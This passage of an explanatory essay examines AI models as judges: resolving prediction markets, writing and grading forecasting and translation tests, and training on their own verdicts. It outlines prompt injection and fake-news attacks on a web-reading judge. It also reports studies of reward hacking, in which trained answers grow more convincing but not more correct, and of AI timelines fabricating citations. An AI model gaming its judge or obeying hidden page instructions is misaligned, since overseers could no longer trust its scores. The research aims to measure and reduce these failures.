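Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence a judge that reads the web. Shortly before a deadline, an attacker might post a plausible but false report that two governments have signed a deal. If several models share one search, as in Kota's design, they all receive the report, and voting may not correct the error. Kota did not test this, but he suggests adding fake documents to the evidence and measuring how far accuracy falls. If only two of the three models accepted a fake, the vote would at least be split.

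Attackers can also manipulate a language model with hidden instructions. The model receives both its prompt and the pages it reads as text, so it can mistake a sentence on a page for an instruction from its operator. An attacker can hide such a sentence from human readers. The visible article may be entirely accurate, so checking its facts would not reveal the attack.

Hall's proposal makes both attacks easier to rehearse because the model, prompt and sources are public from the start. An attacker can try many drafts on a private copy of the judge and publish only one that works. Training a model against a fixed judge carries a similar risk. A contract could make the attack harder by requiring confirmation from several independent outlets. Saving the pages the model read would let traders check for tampering, but this helps only if they can challenge the verdict before the payout.

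AI systems can also get the news wrong without an attacker. Polymarket shows AI-written news timelines beneath some of its markets. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism collected more than 65,000 timeline entries from 152 markets, each with at least $1 million at stake, for *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). One entry falsely reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028 and cited an Associated Press story that did not exist. The AP confirmed that 353 links attributed to it did not belong to real AP stories.

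Other entries took claims from unreliable sites and attributed them to established newspapers. On 23 May 2026, a timeline cited the *Financial Times* as having reported a deal between the United States and Iran, but the link led to a site in a pro-Russian influence network. The real *Financial Times* article described the two countries as "edging closer" to an agreement. CJR found more than a thousand citations of that network across Polymarket, dozens of them attributed to outlets such as Reuters.

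Polymarket labels the timelines as experimental and states that they play no part in resolution, so these errors do not measure any judge's accuracy. However, many of its contracts depend on a consensus of credible reporting. A judge that accepted the 23 May entry would have counted the *Financial Times* as confirming a deal that did not yet exist. A judge with web access might also find the timelines and treat them as evidence, unless its prompt excluded Polymarket's site.

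## Tests that a language model both writes and grades

Kalshi's staff wrote the questions that Kota's models resolved. Language models can also write the questions, which makes it possible to produce thousands of tests. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them. They work at FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting agents, and they wanted to compare forecasters. That takes many questions, because each event happens only once and a good forecaster can be unlucky on any one of them.

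### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

Bosse and colleagues gave the system 2,000 news articles and 500 analyses of the future revenue of S&P 500 companies as sources of question subjects. An agent, here a language model that can search the web and work in steps, read each text and suggested up to seven rough questions. Another agent turned each suggestion into a full question with resolution criteria, which produced 14,073 drafts. In earlier trials without web research, models had invented sources and asked about outdated plans, such as whether a space mission would fly in 2025 after its launch had moved to 2026.

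The drafting instructions cover many of the gaps that caused disputes on Polymarket. They require the agent to define every important term, give a start date as well as a deadline, state the time zone, and name a source that will exist when the question closes. If a word is hard to define, the agent may substitute something easier to count. For example, it could ask whether China or Taiwan will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, instead of whether they will go to war. That leaves less to argue about, but a naval blockade without missiles would count as "No".

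Three more agents checked each draft. One judged whether extra research should lead to a better forecast, one whether informed people would agree on the outcome, and one whether an AI agent could find the answer. A draft passed only if all three gave it the top rating. A fourth agent made a quick forecast to catch questions with obvious answers, but it found so few that the researchers kept them. After the system removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one draft in nine.

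The questions covered events between mid-October and the end of December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided those. The system resolved 436 questions to "Yes" and 1,058 to "No", and annulled 5.

### What the human audit found

An expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, which took 13 minutes each on average. Compared with the expert's answers, the system made four mistakes. It resolved one question to "Yes" that should have been "No", and another to "No" that should have been "Yes". It also annulled only one of the three questions that the expert found needed annulment, and gave answers to the other two.

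An agent had rated all three questions "very certainly" resolvable. However, a US government shutdown had stopped the data for one, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the required figures.

Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system resolves about 5 percent of questions wrongly, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 9.8 percent. They also estimate that about 4 percent of its questions need annulment, and compare this favourably with roughly 8 percent on Metaculus, where people write the questions. But the range around their 4 percent estimate extends to 8.4 percent, so the sample is too small to show that the machine-written questions are better.

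Outside forecasters also rated 149 of the questions. They accepted about three-quarters, called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 (8 percent) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. In the audit, 3 percent needed annulment. Both figures can be right, because a badly worded question causes trouble only if the outcome is one that its wording doesn't clearly cover. A contract on Zelensky's suit, for example, would have resolved without dispute if he had worn his usual military clothes.

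The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. All five annulments came from Opus, which was given only the questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. If 3 percent of the questions needed annulment, that would be about 45. A judge that never annuls hides the author's mistakes, because every defective question still produces an answer and affects somebody's score.

Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini 3 Pro, which they say tends to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allow the source. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it calls for a "YES or NO" resolution and mentions annulment only later, in the instructions to justify the answer and list the weaknesses.

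The agents also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that the Treasury had not added them. The list is a database searched through a form, and most agents struggled with pages that require filling one in. Kota's models made a similar mistake when no article reported the outcome directly.

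### When the judge is also a forecaster

Bosse and colleagues used the questions to compare five models. Each model gave a probability for "Yes", and the researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The researchers averaged the scores over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

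| Forecaster | Model that did the research | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 |

Gemini 3 Pro was both the best forecaster and the main judge. It did not write the questions, because the agents had written them before it was released. It forecast from research that GPT-5 had gathered in October, so the two leading models had the same evidence.

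Using the same model to forecast and judge matters because it can make the same mistake in both roles. Suppose the true answer to a question is "No", but the Gemini agents misread a term and resolve it to "Yes". If Gemini 3 Pro misread the term the same way when forecasting, it may have given "Yes" a probability of 0.9. Its score, where lower is better, is then 0.01 instead of the correct 0.81. A rival forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

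Gemini 3 Pro gains 0.80 on that question. Its average lead over GPT-5 was 0.015, or about 22.4 in total over the 1,494 questions that counted, so 28 such mistakes would equal the whole lead (22.4 / 0.80). The audit found 2 wrong yes-or-no answers in 100, which would mean about 30 in the full set, although with so small a sample the number could easily be anywhere from 10 to 100.

This calculation shows that the design cannot rule out such a bias, not that any bias occurred. It assumes that every mistake helps Gemini 3 Pro, although some would presumably help GPT-5. It also assumes that the two forecasts are far apart. A wrong resolution to "Yes" improves the score of a forecast of *p* relative to a rival's forecast of *q* by 2(*p* − *q*). With forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6, the gain is only 0.20, and it would take 112 mistakes to produce the lead.

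The rest of the ranking shows no sign of favouritism towards Google's models. Newer and larger models did better within each family, as expected from skill alone, and the two older Gemini models came last. Their low ranks are weak evidence against favouritism, though, because those models also used different research.

The researchers could have avoided the overlap by having Opus 4.5, which was not among the forecasters, resolve every question instead of only the disputed ones. They could also have reported separate scores using Opus's answers, to see whether the forecasters' ranking changed. They used the same judge more safely in another experiment, in which Gemini 3 Pro forecast 500 questions twice, the second time after GPT-5 had researched and forecast several smaller questions about each one. Gemini's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Any bias the judge had towards Gemini should have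 affected both sets of forecasts in much the same way.

FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* argues that forecasting questions are "cleanly objectively scoreable if you wait long enough". That is true of many events, but the score depends on how each question is resolved, and detecting smaller differences between forecasters requires more accurate resolutions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor called BTF-2 that can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score. It has 1,417 questions, so about seven mistakes of the kind described above would create a difference that large.

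FutureSearch has published an explanation, with citations, of how each BTF-2 question resolved, so outsiders can look for mistakes. On the next version, BTF-3, FutureSearch lists its own agent first, with a score of 0.116. Epoch AI, a research group, republishes BTF-3 results from FutureSearch's page, so Epoch AI's listing is not an independent check of the resolutions.

Forecasts can help auditors decide which questions to recheck. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes another workflow that writes and resolves its own questions. It tested agents built on eight leading models, and on about a quarter of its 287 questions they did worse on average than a constant forecast of 0.5. Those events may have been surprising, or the workflow may have resolved some of the questions wrongly, which would penalise forecasters who were confident and right.

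### A test that each model wins

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured how much a model gains from writing and judging its own test. They tested translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which have relatively little written material for models to learn from. All three models translated every text into English. The model that wrote a text then marked all three translations of it from 1 to 6, and the researchers converted the marks into rankings.

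| Translator | Average rank on Gemini's test | On GPT-4.1's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on the test it wrote and graded, and Claude came last on both of the other models' tests. A developer choosing a translator would have picked a different model depending on which test they used.

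Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests:

*bias*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢᵢ − (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ *θ*ᵢₒ

Here *θ*ᵢₒ is the average rank of model *i* on the test by model *o*, *n* is the number of models, and the sum runs over every model except *i*. First place is rank 1, so a negative self-bias means the model ranks better on its own test than it does on average on the other models' tests. Claude's rank was 1.123 on its own test and averaged 1.673 on the other two, so its self-bias was −0.550.

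The bias could come from writing the test, judging the translations, or both. Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of writing by keeping the models' texts but scoring the translations with MetricX-QE, a separate program for rating translations. They isolated the effect of judging by having the models score translations of human-written texts.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
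|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges the answers | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes and judges | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Using an outside judge does not make a test neutral. GPT-4.1 kept most of its advantage when a separate program scored the translations, because the texts suited it. Claude's advantage came mainly from its judging.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing a test and the bias from judging it compound. Their figures only partly support this. All three models favoured themselves more when they both wrote and judged than when they only wrote, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed even more self-bias when they only judged, working from translations of human texts. Only Claude's bias was largest when it did both. The researchers caution that the judging-only figures come from different texts and are not directly comparable, so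 the experiment does not show how much writing the test adds to a judge's bias.

### Why a model does well on its own test

One cause is that a model may write texts it knows how to translate. In the main experiment, the models had to supply a reference translation with each text. Translations of Gemini's Bemba texts scored 8.49 on MetricX-QE, where lower is better, when it wrote only the texts, and 2.73 when it also supplied reference translations. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4.1 and Claude. But the bias remained without the reference translations. On Bemba, it was −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude.

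Xu and colleagues put more weight on each model's writing habits. Although the prompts asked for varied subjects, lengths and styles, each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even on unrelated topics. A model may translate its own phrases more easily, and as a judge it may prefer translations in its own style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites research by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to text they found predictable, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so this preference can look like favouritism towards its own writing.

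The writing broke down into repetition in 22.3 percent of Gemini's texts and 5.8 percent of GPT-4.1's, but in none of Claude's. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated a word dozens of times, then translated the passage as an ordinary sentence about "carrying out various other activities". When translating Gemini's broken Bemba texts, Gemini kept the repetition 81 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 87 percent and Claude 95 percent. Repetition can explain only part of the bias, since Claude wrote no broken texts but had the largest bias overall.

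More varied texts reduced the advantage. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers selected the 50 most alike and the 50 least alike. With MetricX-QE as the judge, Gemini's self-bias went from −0.240 to −0.170 on the more varied set, GPT-4.1's from −0.296 to −0.195, and Claude's from −0.205 to 0.045, which means Claude no longer had an advantage.

The results varied more between models when the models also acted as judges. Gemini's self-bias shrank from −0.400 to −0.250, but Claude's shrank only from −0.685 to −0.600, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed. All three still favoured themselves, perhaps because varied texts do not remove a judge's own preferences. The method also requires a model to write four texts for every one it uses.

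### How far the translation results apply

Most of the bias appeared when the models translated out of languages they write poorly. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was no larger than 0.15 in either direction, and some models ranked themselves lower than the others did. In translation from Chinese to English, each model gave its own work the highest average mark, but only by tiny margins. Most of the marks were close to the maximum of 6, which left little room for favouritism to show.

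Xu and colleagues also had the models write and judge open-ended questions for chatbots. They report near-zero self-bias in English and Korean and much stronger bias in Bemba and Aymara. The English result holds for Gemini (−0.018) and Claude (0.005) but not for GPT-4.1, whose self-bias was nearly the same in English (−0.205) as in Bemba (−0.218). A developer therefore cannot assume that a test in English has little self-bias for every model.

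The other models used for comparison may be wrong about a model's quality. The formula can also make a fair model look biased. Suppose three translators are equally good, so each should have an average rank of 2. One ranks itself first on its own test and leaves the other two at 2.5, while the other two tests are fair. The biased model's self-bias is 1 − 2 = −1. Each fair model has a rank of 2 on its own test and an average of 2.25 on the other two, so its self-bias is 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, even though it did not favour itself. Some of the negative figures in the translation study may reflect this effect.

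The shop could measure its own model in the same way. It would need at least two models to take the test, and a second model to write and grade another test on the same returns policy. If the shop's model did much better on the test it wrote than on the other, the staff would have reason to doubt its score of 94. Even if the results matched, both tests might still lack a question about when the 30 days begin.

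Models can be more useful for testing other models than for testing themselves. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all ranked three weaker open models in the same order on Bemba, although GPT-4.1 rated Alibaba's Qwen3 somewhat lower than the other two did. Self-bias matters less when the judge is not one of the models being tested and those models differ widely in performance.

### Whether newer judges favour themselves

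Several studies from 2026 examine only judging, and their results are mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgements, but Qwen ranked them higher than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias, which suggests that the judges were responding to the writing.

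Pombal and colleagues found an extreme case in programming, where they could check verdicts by running the code. GPT-5 judged whether programs would pass particular tests and was right 97 percent of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly judge that it would pass if GPT-5 had written the program as if an unrelated model had. One plausible reason is that whatever led GPT-5 to write a bug also led it to miss the bug when reading. That would be the same kind of shared mistake as in the forecasting example, and it could happen even if GPT-5 wasn't trying to win.

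Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference moved scores by up to 10 points on medical conversations, where the criteria were less objective. Some judges scored their own outputs more harshly than those of other models. A majority vote of five models reduced the bias on an instruction-following test but did not remove it.

Other results are much less worrying. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports that Yang and colleagues had 20 judges compare answers of equal quality, and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them. The paper also cites research in which only about half of previously reported cases of self-preference passed a stricter statistical test, and a finding that strong judges mostly prefer their own answers on checkable tasks because those answers are right.

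In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models each scored 300 model-made selections three times. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, self-preference disappeared on three of the four criteria once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. Labelling a selection as the judge's own was still enough to change its score.

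*M-GATE* (2026), a newer translation test, reports a smaller effect than Xu and colleagues did. It used one judge each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and compared each judge's score for a response with the average of the other two. Only the Google judge clearly favoured its own maker's models, and a judge scoring its own model changed the three-judge average by about 0.01. Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the influence of any one judge's self-preference.

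One biased judge can change a ranking. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scientists' requests, uses three judges, two of which are also among the models it ranks. One judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family, second of nine, while the other two ranked Luna fourth.

There is less evidence about models that write the questions but don't grade the answers. In *SemVerBench* (2026), language models wrote some of the questions about compatible software versions, but programs determined the right answers. No model did significantly better on questions from its own family, and Gemini did significantly worse, scoring 70 percent on them. Each model had only 60 questions from its family, so the comparison could easily have missed an advantage of ten points. Still, the result suggests that a model gains less from writing the questions when a program determines the answers.

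Comparing models with one another also cannot reveal a preference they all share. *M-GATE* gives the example of a panel of judges that all prefer phrasing typical of language models. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), a Gemini judge and an OpenAI judge both rated model-written questions slightly higher than real questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. The OpenAI judge gave Gemini's questions 4.68, GPT's 4.66 and the SAT's 4.64, so it did not favour its own family. The differences are small, but they are relevant to FutureSearch's checks, where models rated questions that models had written.

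### Criteria that a judge writes for itself

A model can also write the marking criteria instead of the questions. In the baseline procedure in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge reads a user's request and writes four to seven yes-or-no criteria before seeing any answers, so it cannot adapt the criteria to an answer it already prefers. It then uses them to choose between two answers.

To isolate the effect of who writes the criteria, *RubricBench* kept the judge fixed and changed only the source of the criteria, then measured how often the judge chose the answer that people preferred. Guessing would be right half the time.

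| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

All seven judges were more accurate with human-written criteria than with criteria they wrote themselves, by 22 to 28 points. The models could apply good criteria fairly well but had trouble writing them. The low scores overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers chose difficult pairs of answers, including some where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. The experiment did not test whether the judges favoured their own answers.

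The criteria that models wrote often omitted requirements that the request left unstated. One user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be after 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human criteria required an answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's criteria covered the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3 percent to one that asked for the rate. Another user wanted a program to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human criteria required an answer to say that this was impossible, but the model's criteria favoured an answer that claimed to have done it.

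This failure is a particular problem when the same model also takes the test. If the model does not detect that the interest rate is missing, it may leave the point out of its criteria, use an assumed rate in its answer and then mark the answer right. This can happen even if the model does not identify the answer as its own.

Lin instead had GPT-5.6 Sol take the grading criteria from published examination papers by extracting their official answers and marking rules. Other models then graded with them. As a check, these judges also marked blank papers, which all received zero, and the official answers, which averaged 99 percent of full marks. But six questions had no marking rules, and some of those also had no official answer. On these six, the average marks for different models' answers were about five times closer together than on the other questions. Most of the six were writing tasks,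 where answers may be harder to tell apart anyway, but a grader that gives nearly every model the same mark is little help in choosing between them.

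## Training a model on its own verdicts

A biased judge inflates a score by a roughly fixed amount when people only read the score, but the bias can grow when the score is used for training. Training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that were rewarded, and a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a right one. If the shop trained its assistant on the answers the assistant had marked right, those examples would include "30 days from delivery", and the assistant would give that wrong answer to more customers.

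Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that a model first exploits the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the model already gives that kind of answer and how often the judge accepts it. They found that exploitation occurred only on problems the model usually got wrong.

### Generate, judge, prefer, repeat

In the basic training loop, a model answers each question several times and then judges its own answers. A program pairs an answer the model judged good with one it judged bad, and training shifts the model towards the first. The updated model then starts the next round.

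Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran an early version of this method with Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first trained the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a training pair.

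After two rounds of training on its own verdicts, the model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 20.4 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, up from 9.9 percent. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7 percent of pairs, up from 78.7 percent. But its answers had become 2.3 times as long, and language models tend to give long answers higher marks. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with known answers, fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their method allows reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

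### A hidden answer key

Detecting reward hacking requires a measure of correctness that the judge cannot affect. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses the known answers to GSM8K for this. A program compared each final answer with the correct number, which was never shown to the judge or used in training.

Zhou trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, in a terse format with its usual step-by-step reasoning switched off. The same model marked the answers, and training favoured the accepted answers over the rejected. Zhou then tested the model on 1,319 other problems and repeated the experiment three times.

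The judge's pass rate for the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, while the model's true accuracy barely changed, going from 20.9 to 20.2 percent.

Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, training might have made the judge more lenient. To check, Zhou took a sample of 128 problems and had the original, untrained judge mark wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65 percent of the earlier ones and 89 percent of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average after training, so length does not explain the increase.

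Zhou also ran the same training with the answer key as the reward. The difference between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three points. Only the reward differed between the two runs, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts.

### How far the pass rate can drift from accuracy

Let *p* again be the model's accuracy and *f* the judge's false-positive rate, and let *m* be its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. Subtracting *p* from the expected score in Lee and colleagues' formula, with 1 − *m* as the share of right answers accepted, gives the gap:

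gap = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f* − *p* = (1 − *p*)*f* − *pm*

Before training, *p* was 0.209, *f* was 0.651 and *m* was 0.036. The formula gives a gap of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches the difference between the pass rate of 0.716 and the accuracy of 0.209. After training, *f* rose to 0.906 in the run for which Zhou reports detailed rates, and the formula gives a gap of 0.716. The average gap over all three runs was 0.735.

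The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so that *f* is 1 and *m* is 0. It then equals 1 − *p*. Zhou calls this ceiling falsifiable, but it mostly restates the fact that a pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent. It could fail only when calculated from the accuracy before training, if training then made the model less accurate. How close each model came to its ceiling is more informative:

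| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, terse arithmetic answers | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, terse arithmetic answers | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic with written reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

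When the model wrote out its reasoning, it made far fewer mistakes, but the judge still accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers that remained. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the judge was stricter than the answer key and did not inflate the pass rate.

### Why other judges accepted the same answers

An obvious precaution is to ask a different company's model. Zhou had several models mark the Qwen3-4B answers, with these shares of wrong answers accepted:

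| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, from Google | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The final 55 percent comes from the most favourable of three runs, and the average was 65 percent.

Zhou's explanation is that none of these judges has the answer key, so each relies on how plausible an answer looks. An answer with clean steps and one arithmetic slip looks plausible to all of them. Training against one judge makes wrong answers look more plausible, so the other judges become more likely to accept them too. After training, all three judges accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not unanimously accepted before. In 117 of those cases, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

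The panel failed mainly because each judge accepted most wrong answers. The judges' errors were also correlated, as were those of Kota's models on market questions, but even if the three had erred independently after training, they would have unanimously accepted 47 percent of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The panel was hardly better than Llama alone, and Llama was strict with right answers too, rejecting about 35 percent of them.

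Training against the whole panel raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 percent.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject an answer if it was unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. It could see the proposed answer and did not have to commit to a different one.

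The remedy that worked was to make the judge write down its own final answer first and accept the model's answer only if the two matched. With the proposed answer still visible, the same Qwen3-4B judge then accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, or about one of the roughly 90 in a sample of 128 problems. A stricter version, in which the judge never saw the proposed answer, was run on all 1,319 problems and accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers before training and 1.0 percent after. It also accepted 97 percent of right answers. Writing its own answer first reduced the share of wrong answers the Llama judge accepted to 3.5 percent.

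A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its error rate, which was about 7 percent here. The earlier false-positive rate of 71.9 percent is about ten times that limit, a sign that the judge was relying on the answer it had been shown.

The experiment's conditions favoured this remedy. The judge solved 93 percent of the problems, while the same model solved only 21 percent when it had to answer tersely. A judge won't usually be that much better at the task than the model it is judging. In a repeat with Gemma as the trained model, the judge that solved problems first could reason for up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), while the ordinary judge had 256, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

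Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and a judge picked the one it rated best for each problem. When Qwen3-1.7B was the judge, it passed about 88 percent of its picks, but only 29 percent of the picks worked, a gap of 59 percentage points. When the judge committed to its own solution before judging, the gap widened to 64 points for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, but narrowed from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B.

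Zhou then used the stricter version of the judge, which solves each problem without seeing the model's answer, as the reward in training. In three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the inflation did not occur. Even with a reliable judge, however, the model's accuracy at arithmetic barely changed.

The method also needs answers that a program can match. The shop's judge could read the policy and write "30 days from purchase" before looking at the assistant's reply, but if the reply said "a month after you paid", somebody would still have to decide whether the two answers were the same.

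### Does this happen in larger models?

Zhou trained small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and deliberately lowered their accuracy by suppressing their reasoning. Even then, the result varied between runs. When Gemma-3-12B was both the trained model and the judge, the pass rate rose in three of five runs and stayed flat or fell slightly in the other two.

The effect also appears when reasoning is not suppressed. Qwen3-1.7B could reason at length about the programming problems, yet the gap there grew from 20 points for a single program to 59 for the one the judge picked from 16. The cases that show the effect all involve a model that is often wrong, as models also are when developers train them on problems at the limit of their ability.

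*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern at Google DeepMind with a more capable model. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with reasoning enabled. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined while its reward kept rising. In ordinary use, developers would have no answer key, so they would not know when to stop training.

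Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which was the same model with a different prompt. The critic argued against each answer and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3 percent, and the critic recovered about 45 percent of the difference.

The critic made training slower and harder to balance. In early trials it also learned to exploit the judge, winning almost every case with long critiques, until the researchers imposed limits of 50 to 150 words. Those limits sometimes prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

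### When the model also writes the tests

Running a program on tests removes the language-model judge, but if the model writes the tests too, easy tests can pay.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rewards a program by the share of tests it passes, *P*. Half of the tests' reward is for being valid, and half is for the share that the program fails. If one model collected both rewards and all its tests were valid, its total would be *P* + 0.5 + 0.5(1 − *P*), or 1 + 0.5*P*. The model would earn 1.2 with hard tests that the program passes 40 percent of the time, and 1.5 with trivial tests that it always passes. This is a simplification, because training treats writing code and writing tests as separate tasks, but it shows how a gain in one role can outweigh a loss in the other.

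One precaution is to hide the program from the test writer. In the self-play system that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, one model wrote both the programs and the tests, but it saw only the problem description when writing the tests. This kept it from choosing tests that its program was sure to pass, but also from targeting that program's likely bugs.

Code-A1 instead trains two separate models with opposing rewards, so the test writer can safely read the program it is testing. In one problem, the program had to find every distinct set of three numbers from a list that added up to a target. It sometimes returned the same set twice, and none of the eight reference tests caught this. After training, the test writer produced lists full of repeated numbers, which exposed the bug.

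Wang and colleagues measured the resulting programmers on three fixed benchmarks, with these average scores:

| Size of model | Before training | Reference tests | Self-play, program hidden | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Training with any of the three sets of tests produces most of the improvement. Code-A1 leads the reference tests by one point or less, a gap small enough that repeated runs might change it. Wang and colleagues call the reference tests human-annotated, although KodCode, the dataset that supplied the training problems, describes itself as synthetic. Within Code-A1, letting the test writer read the program did seem to matter, since hiding it lowered the smallest model's score from 57.0 to 55.0.

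Both systems first ran each new test on a known correct solution and replaced any wrong expected output, so neither was entirely self-scored. Without such a solution, a model could mark a correct program wrong because it had miscalculated the expected output of its own test.

### Answer keys made by majority vote

R-Zero, a self-play system for mathematics, has no correct solutions to check answers against. One copy of a model writes questions, another answers each several times, and the most common answer becomes the key. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of these keys fell from 79 to 63 percent during training. *AERO* (2026) tested majority voting in another self-play system and found that 35 percent of the keys were right by the fifth round. It attributes the decline to harder questions, which the question writer is supposed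 to produce.

More of the questions also failed to make sense in later rounds. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol check 200 R-Zero questions from each of five rounds, and the share it judged valid fell from 76.5 to 39.5 percent. R-Zero keeps only questions on which between 30 and 80 percent of the answers agree, to discard those that are too easy or too hard. In the fifth round, only 27.6 percent of the questions it kept were valid. This is probably because a question with a missing condition produces scattered answers, just as a difficult one does, so the filter can't separate the two.

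### Open-ended tasks and a frozen judge

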